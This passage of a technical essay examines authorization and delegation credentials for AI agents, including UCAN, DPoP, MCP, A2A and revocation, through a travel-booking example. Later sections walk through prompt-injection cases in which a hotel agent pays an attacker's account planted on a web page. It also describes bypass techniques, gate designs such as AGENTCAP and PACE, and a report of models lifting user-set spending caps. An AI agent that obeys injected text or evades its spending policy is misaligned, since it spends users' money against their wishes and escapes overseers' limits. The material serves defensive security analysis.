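The stronger argument for the subset rule is that it limits the effect of mistakes. Zou and colleagues point out that with signed limits, no later policy change or faulty decision can grant more than the previous stage allowed. Suppose a malicious web page persuades Skyway to ask for the user's bank statements "to confirm the budget". Under the subset rule, the request fails however plausible it sounds, because Atlas never had that authority. With AAuth, the Person Server has to decide whether a holiday booking calls for bank statements, and it may decide wrongly.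 For money and private data, the subset rule looks like the safer default, with separate grants for exceptions.

Zagidulin and Caballero call the disagreement a genuine philosophical split. The booking service can check a UCAN chain itself to confirm that nobody widened the user's grant. Under AAuth, it relies on a Person Server's approval of the access, so premise 4 depends on that server being secure and making sound approval decisions.

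### The Agent Identity Protocol and its 600 attacks

Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol, published in March 2026, is one of the few designs with measurements for whole chains. It has a compact format for a single step, which takes 356 bytes, and a chained format based on Biscuit. The chained format has three kinds of block:

- The authority block comes first. The person or system that starts the task signs it, and it sets the permitted tools, the budget, the expiry time and the maximum number of delegations, which is three by default.
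- A delegation block names the giver and the recipient, narrows the authority and states the purpose. The giver signs it.
- An optional completion block contains a hash of the result, the cost and whether anyone has verified the result. The agent that did the work signs it.

In Prakash's example, an orchestrating agent starts with a $5.00 budget and access to every tool. It gives a research agent $0.50 for searching and browsing, and the research agent gives a short-lived helper $0.10 for searching only. The helper reports that it spent $0.03. That figure is only the helper's own claim unless the research agent or an outside party checks it and also signs it.

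Prakash defines the budgets as ceilings for each token, and the verifier doesn't track spending. The software that runs the agents therefore has to enforce the total across siblings.

Prakash implemented the protocol in Python and Rust and measured chains of different lengths on a laptop:

| Delegations | Size, Python | Size, Rust | Verification, Python | Verification, Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
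| 0 | 444 bytes | 520 bytes | 0.110 ms | 0.188 ms |
| 1 | 832 bytes | 940 bytes | 0.178 ms | 0.292 ms |
| 3 | 1,512 bytes | 1,696 bytes | 0.315 ms | 0.516 ms |
| 5 | 2,196 bytes | 2,448 bytes | 0.447 ms | 0.745 ms |

The first delegation adds slightly more data to the token than later ones, which each add 340 to 380 bytes. Rust is usually the faster language, but it is slower here because its Biscuit library evaluates the conditions more thoroughly. In ten runs with two agents using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model, creating, extending and verifying the tokens took 2.35 milliseconds of an average total of 2,749. Speed is therefore no reason to avoid signed chains, at least when a language model is doing the work.

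Prakash also tested the protocol, ordinary signed tokens and a system with no authentication against six kinds of attack, 100 times each. The system with no authentication blocked none of the attacks.

| Attack | Blocked by the protocol | Blocked by ordinary signed tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Using a tool outside the grant | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Delegating more times than allowed | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
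| Using an expired token | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Signing with an unrelated key | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Leaving the purpose blank | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Altering a token | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

The table has closer to six results than 600, because presenting an expired token 100 times runs the same check 100 times. A clean record over 600 independent attempts by real attackers would put their success rate below about 0.5% with 95% confidence, since $0.995^{600} \approx 0.05$, but these tests don't support that bound. Prakash also wrote the protocol, the code and the tests. A designer who finds a failing test will normally fix the code before publishing, so a perfect score is expected.

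A suite like this can show that the software performs the checks in its specification. A missing comparison between two tokens would leave a serious hole that no signature check would reveal. In a separate test, all 100 attempts to widen a grant failed, which is good evidence that the software makes this comparison. The suite can't show how the protocol would do against attacks its designer didn't think of. It also omits several attacks that Prakash lists as unsolved or only partly solved, including misuse within the grant, reuse of a stolen token before it expires, and collusion between agents.

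The comparison with ordinary tokens also favours the protocol, because ordinary tokens have no field for a delegation's purpose and were bound to fail that test. Even with the field, an agent that wants to avoid scrutiny can write "research" in it and pass. A comparison with UCAN or ZCAP-LD, which were designed for delegation, would be more informative. Prakash himself calls for a comparison with a real OAuth system.

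### Forbidding further delegation

The limit on the number of delegations was one of the two defences that ordinary tokens lacked. In the trip example, Atlas's token allows Skyway no further delegations. If Skyway signs a grant to a fare-comparison helper anyway, the booking service will reject the longer chain.

But Skyway can use a helper without lengthening the chain. The helper can choose the seats and send its choice to Skyway, which signs the request with its own key. Skyway could also share its key with the helper. Either way, the booking service would receive the same valid chain as if Skyway had worked alone, so a valid chain proves who granted what to whom but not who did the work.

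For this reason, Zagidulin and Caballero call bans on further delegation an anti-pattern, a common solution that makes things worse. Without the ban, Skyway could have given the helper its own narrow token, and the service would have logged the helper's key. With the ban, the helper can still do the work, but its key doesn't appear in the log. Neither UCAN nor ZCAP-LD has a standard way to express such a ban, and Zagidulin and Caballero don't consider this a flaw.

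This argument is convincing for an agent that tries to evade the rule, or whose operator does, but less so for ordinary software errors. A limit of three delegations can stop a faulty agent from starting helpers that start more helpers, because properly written software will respect the limit. Keeping the key in hardware also prevents it from being copied, so Skyway has to relay each request. It can then inspect the helper's choices and refuse a bad one, as a parent agent does in AAuth.

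Zagidulin and Caballero also suggest letting a token carry a request that the service doesn't enforce. Atlas could ask Skyway not to delegate outside its own company, and if Skyway did so anyway, it could record why. An investigator would then have both the request and the explanation. None of the formats they compared supports this yet.

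## Checking a credential when a request arrives

Premise 5 is that the booking service checked the credential against this specific action when the request arrived. Suppose Skyway logs in at 9:00 with a valid delegation chain, and the service then accepts every request over that connection until 10:00. The chain shows what the user and Atlas granted, but the service never checked whether that grant covered the hold it made at 9:40.

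### Where the check happens

A decision point determines whether to allow a request, and an enforcement point in the request's path lets it through or blocks it. They can be parts of one program, or the enforcement point can query the decision point over the network. AuthZEN standardizes that exchange. As Zagidulin and Caballero point out, the authority then stays in the decision point's policies, so the enforcement point has no signed grant to check for itself.

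The booking service can run both components in its own code. It then receives every request for its seats and has access to the current price and any earlier holds.

A gateway, a server that relays traffic to other servers, can check requests from many agents in one place. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026) recommends a gateway that also issues a short-lived token for each tool an agent uses. But a gateway can check only the traffic that passes through it, and only the parts it can read. The Foundation's group found that connections that switch to WebSocket, a two-way stream, escape inspection by tools built for ordinary web requests. If Skyway also has an API key and a direct route to the booking service, the gateway's log is no evidence about what Skyway did there.

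A third possible place to check the credential is a tool server, such as an MCP server between Skyway and the booking service. The tool server receives the tool's name and arguments, then sends its own request to the booking service with its own token. The booking service therefore relies on the tool server to have checked Skyway.

MCP's July 2026 revision makes gateways simpler to run. They can direct traffic by reading the Mcp-Method header instead of inspecting the body of each message (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Composio's *The MCP 2026-07-28 Update* gives an example in which the tool's name appears in both a header and the body. Relying on the header is fine for directing traffic but risky for authorization. If the gateway approves the tool named in the header and the server runs the one named in the body, an attacker can put "search" in the header and "hold" in the body. The server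 has to reject requests in which the two names differ. Even then, the gateway has not read the price, which is only in the body.

### Eleven steps

Skyway now sends its request for two seats at $1,400, together with Atlas's token and the user's. A complete check looks like this:

| Step | What the service does | False conclusion if it skips the step |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Format | Accepts only the token types and signature algorithms on its own list | "The signature is valid", about a token whose algorithm field reads "none" |
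| 2. Signatures | Verifies every signature back to a root key it already accepts | "The user granted this", when the sender invented the user's key |
| 3. Expiry and audience | Confirms that the token is current and names this service | "This grant was for us", when it was for a hotel site |
| 4. Proof of possession | Verifies a fresh signature over this request, made with the holder's key | "Skyway's key was behind this", when the sender had only copied the token |
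| 5. Replay | Looks for the proof's unique number among those already used | "Skyway asked for two holds", when somebody resent its only request |
| 6. Narrowing | Compares each token with its parent | "The user allowed $6,000", when only Atlas did |
| 7. Arguments | Compares the flight, passengers and price with the token's conditions | "Skyway may hold seats, so it may hold these" |
| 8. Revocation | Finds out whether anyone has withdrawn a grant in the chain | "The user still agrees to this" |
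| 9. Budget | Deducts the price from the shared total | "The trip is within budget", when only this purchase is |
| 10. Decision | Refuses unless every step passed, and executes exactly the request it checked | "The check ran, so it must have allowed this" |
| 11. Record | Stores the request, the credentials and the decision | "There is no entry, so there was no request" |

The order matters for only a few of the steps. The service should store a proof's number only after verifying the signature, because otherwise anyone could fill its memory with junk. It deducts from the budget late because if it deducted $1,400 and then discovered that the user had revoked the grant, it would have to put the money back. Checking revocation and the shared budget may also need a network request, whereas checking even a chain of five delegations took under a millisecond in Prakash's tests, so it makes sense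 to reject bad requests before using the network.

Step 10 can fail because operators often run a new policy in a trial mode that logs refusals without blocking anything. An investigator who reads "refused" in such a log might wrongly conclude that the airline never held the seats.

The OpenID Foundation lists what to record: who issued the authority, which agent received it, which person it came from, its scope and audience, its validity period, any narrowing of it, and the final decision at the endpoint. I would add the request's arguments, or at least a hash of them, because without them nobody can repeat step 7 later.

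### What the fresh signature covers

How much step 4 proves depends on what the signature covers. In DPoP, the agent's software signs a small proof for each request. *RFC 9449* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues) specifies that the proof contains the request's method (such as GET or POST), its address without the query string, the time, a unique number, and a hash of the access token. The service can also require the proof to include a nonce, a random value that the service supplies.

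HTTP message signatures are more flexible, because the two sides choose which parts of a web request to sign. *RFC 9421*, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standard for these signatures, has no direct way to sign a request's body, so the sender puts a hash of the body in a header and signs that header. *OAuth Proof of Possession Tokens with HTTP Message Signatures* (Richer, Parecki and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to tie OAuth tokens to these signatures. The draft requires the body's hash when an agent asks for a token, but when the agent uses the token, the hash is required only if it matters to the service's security.

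KYA-OS, one of the schemes that Zagidulin and Caballero evaluate, is a delegation protocol made for MCP. Its proof always includes a hash of the request.

| Part of the request | DPoP | HTTP message signature, draft minimum | KYA-OS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Yes | Yes | The MCP operation instead |
| Address | Without the query string | In full | The recipient's DID instead |
| Token | Its hash | Yes | The signer must be the holder named in the last grant |
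| Body | No | No | Yes |

To see why the last row matters, suppose Skyway wants only to search for flights, and sends this to the booking service's MCP server:

```
POST https://booking.example/mcp

tool:       search_flights
arguments:  Los Angeles to Paris, 12 May, 2 passengers
```

The request passes through a company proxy that decrypts traffic in order to inspect it, and an attacker controls the proxy. The attacker changes the body and leaves everything else alone:

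```
POST https://booking.example/mcp

tool:       hold_seats
arguments:  Los Angeles to Paris, 19 May, 2 passengers, 1480 USD
```

The DPoP proof still verifies. The method and address are the same, the proof is seconds old, its number hasn't been used before, and the token's hash matches. Skyway's token allows holds for two passengers at up to $1,500, so the new arguments also pass. The booking service holds seats for a date a week too late and stores a valid proof from Skyway's key, which would look the same if Skyway had made the mistake itself.

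Every MCP tool call over the web is a POST to one address, so DPoP would not have exposed the change from a search to a hold. If each action had its own address, DPoP would at least have exposed that change. Zagidulin and Caballero give the shared address as the reason KYA-OS signs the operation itself.

A service can use a signed hash of the request body to detect changes to the body. It must require that the signature cover the hash, then hash the body it received and compare the two hashes. If it verifies only the signature, an attacker can change the body undetected by leaving the old hash in the header.

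Fett and colleagues deliberately left the request body out of the DPoP signature to keep DPoP simple, and they argue that the encrypted connection protects the body well enough in many systems. That argument is reasonable if Skyway connects directly to the booking service, but it is weaker for agents because their traffic often passes through gateways. An encrypted connection also normally leaves nothing an investigator could use to verify the body weeks later.

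### Replays and proofs made in advance

A service can stop replays almost completely by remembering each proof's number until the proof expires. Fett and colleagues note that this isn't always feasible when several servers share an address but don't share memory. With ten such servers, each could accept the same copied proof once. Accepting proofs for only a few seconds leaves less time for replays but doesn't rule them out.

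An attacker can also make proofs in advance, because the signer chooses the time written in them. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who signs a batch of future-dated proofs on a bank computer and uses them at home, although the private key never leaves the bank. Someone who controls Skyway for one minute could collect proofs for the rest of the day, but each proof contains the current token's hash and stops working when that token expires. A random nonce from the service prevents signing in advance, as it does at login. Without a nonce, the sender of a valid proof may not have the key.

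### What MCP and A2A require

Developers download software kits for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), so the protocol's rules affect a large share of agents. The current rules, in the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), make authorization optional and apply to servers that agents reach over the web. A server that runs on the agent's own machine and communicates through standard input and output takes its credentials from its environment instead.

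A web server that follows the rules requires a token with every request, so an earlier login isn't enough. It must also confirm that the token was meant for it. If it calls another service, it must use a separate token. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids it to pass on the token it received.

These are bearer tokens, so the basic rules leave out steps 4 and 5. The OpenID Foundation's group reported in March 2026 that a DPoP extension was still in draft. MCP therefore relies on the audience check, which Fett and colleagues consider too cumbersome for many deployments. They prefer to tie tokens to keys. The audience check stops a dishonest hotel site from using Skyway's hotel token at the booking service, but it doesn't stop someone who finds the booking token in the booking service's own logs. A DPoP check would stop that person.

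Software can also fail to follow the rules. In the official Python kit, the audience check is off by default, although the kit prints a warning if the developer hasn't chosen a setting. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, the check will be on by default in version 3.0. Until then, a server can use MCP authorization without performing step 3.

MCP's permissions are named scopes, such as `files:read`. If Skyway's token lacks a required scope, the server refuses the request and names the missing scope. Skyway's software then requests a new token that covers the old scopes and the new one. This saves the user from approving the same scopes repeatedly, but each new token permits more than the last. After searching, holding and paying, Skyway has one token that permits all three, whereas Atlas had separate tokens for holding and buying. A scope such as `seats:hold` also doesn't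 include a price, so the server needs its own rule for step 7.

Agent2Agent (A2A), whose version 1.0.1 appeared in May 2026, is a protocol that lets one agent give tasks to another. *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control*, from AGNTCY, a project that builds identity software for agents, explains that A2A requires an authorization check on every operation but leaves the rules to each agent. An A2A request has no field for the action the sender wants, so if Atlas writes "please hold two seats on the morning flight", Skyway has to work out the action from the text. A gateway between them can check that Atlas may send Skyway messages, but it has no action to compare with those a token allows.

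AGNTCY suggests an extension in which the sender declares the action. The receiver would have to treat the declaration as a limit on what the sender could already do, and still check the work it actually performs. If a declaration could add authority, Atlas could gain permission to buy seats by declaring that it was buying them.

A2A also lets an agent pause a task to request authorization, and the request can pass back through several agents to a person. The protocol doesn't define what the person's answer covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it. An agent isn't allowed to assume that one approval extends to later messages in the same task unless something outside the protocol provides for that. A log entry that reads "authorization requested, task resumed" therefore doesn't show what the person approved. Implementations are still catching up too. Quarkus' *A2A Java SDK 1.2.0.Final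 released* describes how one version of the official Java kit added per-user checks on tasks and the next had to close gaps in them.

### Withdrawing a grant before it expires

Suppose the user cancels the trip at noon, while Skyway's token is valid until 18:00. Nothing in the token changes at noon. The service can learn of the cancellation only from somewhere else, so Subramanian and Sengupta consider revocation extremely hard or impossible if the service checks tokens entirely offline. There are three common compromises:

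- With short lifetimes, the service checks offline and the issuer stops renewing the token.
- With a status list, the issuer publishes a long string of bits, one for each credential, and flips a bit to revoke. The service downloads the list from time to time.
- With a live query, the service asks the issuer about the token at every request. This gives the latest answer, but it adds a delay and tells the issuer each time the agent uses the token.

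Subramanian and Sengupta find the delay acceptable in most cases, since agents are usually online. They also describe a cryptographic accumulator, a short published value that represents all valid tokens. Each token carries evidence that it is in the set, and that evidence becomes invalid once the issuer removes the token. The service still has to fetch the current value to check the evidence.

In November 2026, Zagidulin and Caballero compared which servers have to be reachable at each stage of a delegation. Besides the resource itself, they are:

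| Scheme | First grant | Passing it on | Verifying the grant | Checking revocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth | Authorization server | Authorization server | None for self-contained tokens, if the service has stored the server's keys | Authorization server, or wait for expiry |
| AAuth | Agent's provider, and in some modes the Person Server | Person Server | None, with stored keys | The servers that hold the authority |
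| ZCAP-LD | None | None | None, if the service has the signers' keys | The resource's own records |
| UCAN | None | None | None, if the service has the chain and the keys | The service's own records, which others fill over the network |
| KYA-OS | Usually the resource owner's authorization service | None | A registry that stores the chain | Each issuer's status list |
| AuthZEN | Not defined | Not defined | Decision point | Decision point |

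Their main finding, in the last column, is that every scheme needs somebody to be online for revocation, even though most can verify a grant offline. ZCAP-LD seems to be an exception because the booking service checks only its own records, but the user has to reach the service to record a revocation there. If the user's connection is down, the service will find no revocation and approve the hold, with no sign that a message is missing.

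Revoking a ZCAP-LD grant also cancels everything derived from it, so the user can stop Skyway by revoking Atlas's grant. The OAuth standards don't require this, so a token that Skyway obtained through Atlas may keep working until it expires.

### How long a stolen key is useful

Let $T$ be a token's lifetime, $D$ the time until the operator notices a theft and revokes the token, and $c$ the longest time before the service learns of the revocation. For a live query, $c$ is zero. If the service never asks, $c$ is infinite. A thief who has Skyway's key and current token, but can't obtain new tokens, can use them for at most

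$$E = \min(T,\; D + c)$$

If the key is enough to renew the token, the thief can keep renewing until the operator steps in, and the limit becomes

$$E = D + \min(T,\; c)$$

Suppose the operator notices after six hours:

| Token and check | Thief can't renew | Thief can renew |
|---|---|---|
| Five minutes, offline | 5 minutes | 6 hours 5 minutes |
| One day, offline | 24 hours | 30 hours |
| One day, status list fetched every 10 minutes | 6 hours 10 minutes | 6 hours 10 minutes |
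| One day, live query | 6 hours | 6 hours |

At one request per second, a thief can make up to 300 requests with a token that lasts five minutes and 86,400 with one that lasts a day. A thief who steals the token at a random point in its life and can't renew it has, on average, half that time left, which is 2.5 minutes or 12 hours. The OpenID Foundation's group wants most agent tokens to expire within minutes, but found tokens in production that lasted four months.

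The right-hand column shows that if the stolen key can also renew the token, a five-minute lifetime does almost nothing to limit misuse until somebody notices the theft. Renewal should therefore require something an intruder in the running agent doesn't have, such as a separate key or a fresh hardware report. The damage also depends on whose key in the chain is stolen. A thief with Atlas's key can sign new five-minute tokens for other agents for as long as the user's grant to Atlas lasts.

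Short lifetimes make agents more dependent on the server that issues their tokens. A copy of Skyway that runs all day needs 288 five-minute tokens, so a thousand copies need 288,000 a day, or about 3.3 per second. That is a modest load for a server, but if it goes down, all thousand copies stop working within five minutes.

### When the credential is missing or the check can't finish

Some requests will arrive with no token, with an expired token, or when the service cannot reach the status list. The service can refuse such a request, treat the sender as an anonymous visitor, or fall back on the general permissions of the logged-in account.

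| Response | What happens to the hold | What the record can support later |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The service doesn't make it | A request arrived and failed a particular check |
| Treat as anonymous | The service allows a fare search but no hold | Somebody searched for fares |
| Fall back on the account | The service makes it | Somebody with access to the account held seats |

The most dangerous way to handle a request without a token is to fall back on the permissions of the user's account. Skyway's token limits it to holds of up to $1,500, but the user's account may have no limit. A hijacked Skyway that shares the user's login could then escape its limits by leaving the token out. Relying on the account can also hide the agent's role in the logs. The OpenID Foundation's group describes insurers whose agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters, so the logs attribute the decisions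 to the adjusters.

A service can safely treat a requester as anonymous when it would show the requested content to any visitor. For anything else, an MCP server that uses authorization refuses the request with error 401 if the token is missing, invalid or expired, and 403 if the token lacks the necessary permission. The difference helps an investigator, provided that the service also logs the reason. An expired token with valid signatures shows that its holder had authority until 18:00, whereas a missing token shows nothing about the sender. Some ZCAP-LD services answer "not found" to unauthorized requests to hide whether the resource exists. Skyway's own log would then not reliably show why the request failed.

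The hardest case is a token that looks valid when the service can't reach the revocation list. KYA-OS treats the token as revoked. The OpenID Foundation's group also wants systems to refuse requests when they can't validate the chain of trust, and warns against silently using old stored keys. AAuth is more lenient about keys, and recommends that services keep using stored ones for up to 24 hours after failing to fetch new ones.

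A service that can't reach the revocation list can either refuse requests or allow them. Refusing lets an attacker stop every booking by taking the list offline, while allowing requests lets a thief keep using a revoked token by blocking access to the list. For a free hold that expires by itself, allowing requests for a few minutes seems acceptable. For a payment, refusing is safer, because the user can try again later but may not get the money back.

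A service that continues without completing the revocation check should log that, along with the time of the last revocation list it fetched. If the issuer keeps a dated history of revocations, an investigator can then look up whether the grant was still in force when the service placed the hold. If the entry read only "token valid", the investigator wouldn't know to look.

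## When a valid credential accompanies an action nobody wanted

A service can carry out all eleven steps correctly and still pay the wrong party. Suppose the user has approved the Paris plan, and Haven, the hotel agent, has to pay a $600 deposit. Atlas has given Haven a token that lets it pay hotel deposits of up to $600 from the user's bank account. While looking up how to pay, Haven reads a web page where an attacker has posted a false account number for the hotel. Haven asks the bank to send $600 to that account.

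The bank finds nothing wrong. Haven's key signed the whole request a second ago, the delegation chain leads back to the user, nobody has revoked anything, and $600 is within the limit. The bank pays the attacker and logs the payment as authorised. Premises 1 to 5 hold, but premise 6, that the principal wanted the action, is false.

### How text can redirect an agent

This is prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads changes what it does. As Li, Wang and colleagues point out in *PACE* (2026), it works because the model's instructions and working material share a single context, which determines the model's next action. The attacker needs only a place to write something that Haven will read, not Haven's key or access to its operator's machines.

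Text can change what an agent buys without giving it an instruction. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, tested shopping agents built on AP2, Google's protocol for payments by agents. With one of Google's small models, a single factual claim in a product description made the agent switch to a more expensive item in 73.3% of trials. Training a model to ignore strangers' commands doesn't help much here, because the claim isn't a command. Nor can an agent ignore every fact it reads online, because it needs such facts for tasks like booking a hotel. AP2's own security document, which Louck and colleagues quote, calls preventing prompt injection infeasible and treats every agent as a potential attacker.

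*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) cites a test of 27 models in which the 12 cheaper ones attempted the attacker's action 60% of the time on average, and the 15 flagship models 19%. If a bank can't verify which model is behind Haven's key, it doesn't know which rate is closer to Haven's.

### Signed, permitted and intended

The bank's log supports two of the three claims that a reader might take from it.

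| Claim | Evidence for it | In Haven's case |
|---|---|---|
| Haven's key signed the request | The signature | True |
| The user's grant permitted the payment | The tokens, compared with the request | True |
| The user wanted the payment | Nothing in the credential | False |

Otsuka and colleagues call it a category error to assume that cryptographic correctness implies an action makes sense. Trusted hardware doesn't solve this problem, because a hijacked agent runs the same code as before, so the hardware's measurement of it stays the same.

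As with a key that several agents share, a valid credential leaves the odds where they were. If $H$ means that an attacker caused the request and $W$ that the user wanted it, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(H \mid \text{valid})}{P(W \mid \text{valid})} = \frac{P(H)}{P(W)} \cdot \frac{P(\text{valid} \mid H)}{P(\text{valid} \mid W)}$$

A hijacked Haven passes the bank's checks as easily as an uncompromised one, so the last fraction is about 1. A check is useful for premise 6 only if unwanted requests fail it more often than wanted ones.

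A narrower token would have provided such a check. If the user's grant had named the hotel's account, the bank would have refused the payment after comparing the request's arguments with the token. Mellafe Zuvic distinguishes permission to use a tool from permission to call it with particular values. He audited three widely used kits for building agents (LangChain with LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe's Agent Toolkit) and found that all three restrict which tools an agent may use, but none by default checks the values against a policy before a call runs. In his demonstration with a mock payment system, LangChain carried out a payout to an attacker's account, while a gate with a list of verified accounts refused the same call.

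### AGENTCAP's gate

Haven's operator may have no such list, because it doesn't know in advance which hotel the user will pick. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, describe a gate that can also look at where a value came from. The agent proposes a tool call and declares an intent, such as paying a bill. A policy engine, which is ordinary software outside the model, then checks seven conditions in order:

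1. The agent isn't in a sandbox because of earlier trouble.
2. The tool is in the catalogue.
3. The sensitive arguments come from acceptable sources.
4. The declared intent is on the tool's list of allowed intents.
5. The agent's trust score is high enough.
6. The agent already holds tokens for any steps that must come first.
7. The new token wouldn't complete a forbidden combination, such as access to private data together with a way to send it out.

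If all seven hold, the engine signs a token for this agent, session, action, resource and intent. A separate gateway verifies the token and forwards the call. In simplified form, the banking policy's rule for sending money looks like this:

```
send_money
  allowed intents:  pay_bill, send_payment
  trust score:      0.8 or more
  needed first:     get_balance
  token lifetime:   30 seconds
  calls per token:  1
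  check source of:  recipient
```

For the third condition, the policy's author marks some sources as trusted, such as the user's request and certain fields the application controls, and others as untrusted, such as the free text of emails and web pages. AGENTCAP records where each value came from and refuses a sensitive argument that only untrusted sources support. Haven's account number came only from a web page, so the policy engine would refuse to issue a token for the payment. If the user had typed the same number, the payment would go through, even if the number also appeared on the page.

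The hotel's real account number would probably also come from a web page, so AGENTCAP would reject it too. To let Haven pay anyone, the operator has to find a trustworthy source of account numbers, such as a payment company's register of hotels.

The trust score can also block legitimate payments. It starts at 0.8, and each refused or abnormal call cuts it by 30%, so three in a row bring it to 0.27 and put the agent in the sandbox. Each normal call raises the score by only 1% of its distance from 1. With these values, a single refusal would bar Haven from sending money until about 79 later calls had gone normally. An attacker might therefore be able to stop Haven from paying the deposit, even without being able to steal it.

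### Results on 2,003 attacked cases

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AGENTCAP on two public benchmarks. AgentDojo simulates work in banking, travel, Slack and an office suite, with 97 benign cases and 949 that contain an attack. InjecAgent has 1,054 cases that contain an attack, and they added 51 benign ones made from its 17 user tasks. They ran GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, both since superseded, once on each set, with and without AGENTCAP.

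| Benchmark and model | Attacks that succeeded, without | With | User's task completed under attack, without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 73.61% | 74.88% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0.00% | 75.68% | 75.04% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 74.10% | 69.92% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0.00% | 72.96% | 69.92% |

On clean AgentDojo tasks, completion fell by 3.1 percentage points with GPT-4o (three of 97 tasks) and 7.2 points with GPT-5.4 (seven of 97). On InjecAgent, it fell by 3.9 points with GPT-4o (two of 51 tasks) and 2.0 points with GPT-5.4 (one of 51).

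The results come from single runs, so small differences could easily be chance. One example is GPT-4o's apparent gain in usefulness under attack on AgentDojo, which comes from about 12 cases. Successful attacks on the same benchmark fell from 433 to about 48, a drop far too large to be chance.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the last fraction in Bayes' rule. For GPT-4o on AgentDojo, successful attacks fell to about 11% of their former number, and completed clean tasks to about 96%. If successful attacks caused 1% of the payments that reach the gate, they would cause only about 0.12% of those that pass. This assumes that real attacks resemble the benchmark's, which were fixed in advance. A real attacker could study the gate and look for whatever passes. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao leave such adaptive attackers to future work. Li and colleagues tried a small adaptive search against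 their own defence, PACE. The search reached 21 of 30 targets on an undefended agent and none of the 30 on a defended one, which is still compatible with a true success rate of up to 11.4%.

Three kinds of attack got past AGENTCAP with GPT-4o. Some aimed only at the agent's written reply, so there was no tool call to stop. Others used an argument the policy didn't protect, and the rest reached a protected argument through a field nobody had labelled as untrusted.

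Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao used GPT-4o on AgentDojo to compare AGENTCAP with Progent, an earlier system in which a model writes the policy for each task at runtime. Both systems let through about the same share of attacks, but AGENTCAP completed 78.35% of clean tasks against Progent's 68.04%, and 74.88% against 59.64% under attack. They attribute the gap to Progent's policies, which often allow only the argument values that the model expected. However, they wrote AGENTCAP's AgentDojo policies themselves after reading the benchmark's tool and task descriptions, and froze them before the test. The comparison is therefore partly between policies written by people who had seen the tasks and policies written by a model at runtime. An operator whose users can ask for anything can't read the tasks beforehand, so its position is closer to Progent's.

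### Which part did the work

AGENTCAP combines narrow tokens with a check on where arguments came from, and no test on either benchmark uses one without the other. The closest test is a small controlled scenario with three malicious calls, all of which AGENTCAP blocked. A simpler system that limited only token lifetime and the number of calls let eight calls through before its budget ran out. This suggests that time and call limits aren't enough, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the argument check.

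AGENTCAP issues a token only after a call has passed all seven conditions, and the gateway then compares the token with that same call. In a benchmark where nobody steals or reuses tokens, the gateway should have very little left to refuse, so the conditions probably stopped most of the attacks. The tokens mainly protect against theft, reuse and excessive delegation.

Two other systems have the kind of ablation that AGENTCAP lacks. Li and colleagues switched three parts of PACE on and off in every combination, over 1,167 cases. One part compares a call's effects with permissions that PACE derives from the user's request. Another blocks risky calls that untrusted text or secret data may have influenced. On AgentDojo, either part alone cut successful attacks from 37.4% to zero, but task completion fell from 76.8% to 64.6% with the permission check and to 13.6% with the influence check. The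 permission check combines nine requirements, including budget, freshness and delegation, so the ablation doesn't isolate the argument check either.

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, come closer with PACT, which gives each argument a role. A web page may supply the text of an email, for example, but not its recipient. PACT tags every value $v$ with its set of sources $O(v)$ and a trust level $\tau(v)$. When the agent combines two values, the result keeps all the sources and the lower trust level:

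$$O(v) = O(v_1) \cup O(v_2), \qquad \tau(v) = \min(\tau(v_1), \tau(v_2))$$

A false account number therefore doesn't become trustworthy when Haven copies it into a summary and Atlas reads it there. In controlled tests, removing the roles cut completed tasks from 100% to 40% without improving security. Removing the tracking across steps did not affect usefulness but lowered security from 100% to 80%.

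On AgentDojo, PACT had to work out sources and roles automatically. It stopped every attack on the three strongest models and completed 38% to 46% of tasks, compared with 46% to 60% without a defence. But the undefended models had failed only one to three of the 27 attack tasks, so there was little to improve. On 20 real MCP tools, PACT identified the source correctly only 77.4% of the time. *AGATE* (2026), which describes a similar defence, reports that matching a value to its source is harder when an agent rewrites the value or reuses legitimate content.

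### A correct policy and no way around the gate

AGENTCAP guarantees only that a call satisfies the configured policy before it reaches a tool. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao assume that an attacker can't bypass this check. As with any gateway, that assumption fails if Haven also has an API key and a direct route to the bank, so the operator has to keep such keys in a separate component. According to *Proof of Execution* (2026), the record of an agent's actions is also complete for investigators if only the component that executes those actions holds the credentials.

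The gate's own code can also be wrong. Mellafe Zuvic's early version rejected amounts above a ceiling but let through the value "not a number", because the check for whether that value exceeds the ceiling is never true. He found the mistake in testing, and the corrected gate accepts only finite amounts within the range.

The second assumption is that the policy is right. AGENTCAP includes an analyser that checks policies for contradictions. In a customer-service policy, it found two conflicting rules that made it impossible for any agent to get permission to delete a customer. But the analyser can't detect when a policy wrongly marks a source as trusted.

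The agent must also be unable to change the policy, because a spending cap it can raise won't constrain it once it is hijacked. Researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale tested ten frontier models, and nine bypassed user-set policies to lift spending caps, according to PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026). Mellafe Zuvic goes further, requiring that no part of a policy come from a model's output, even during drafting. The drawback of this rule is that it excludes systems like Progent. For small payments, having a person carefully review a model's draft seems an acceptable compromise.

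### Intent in the agent's words and in the user's

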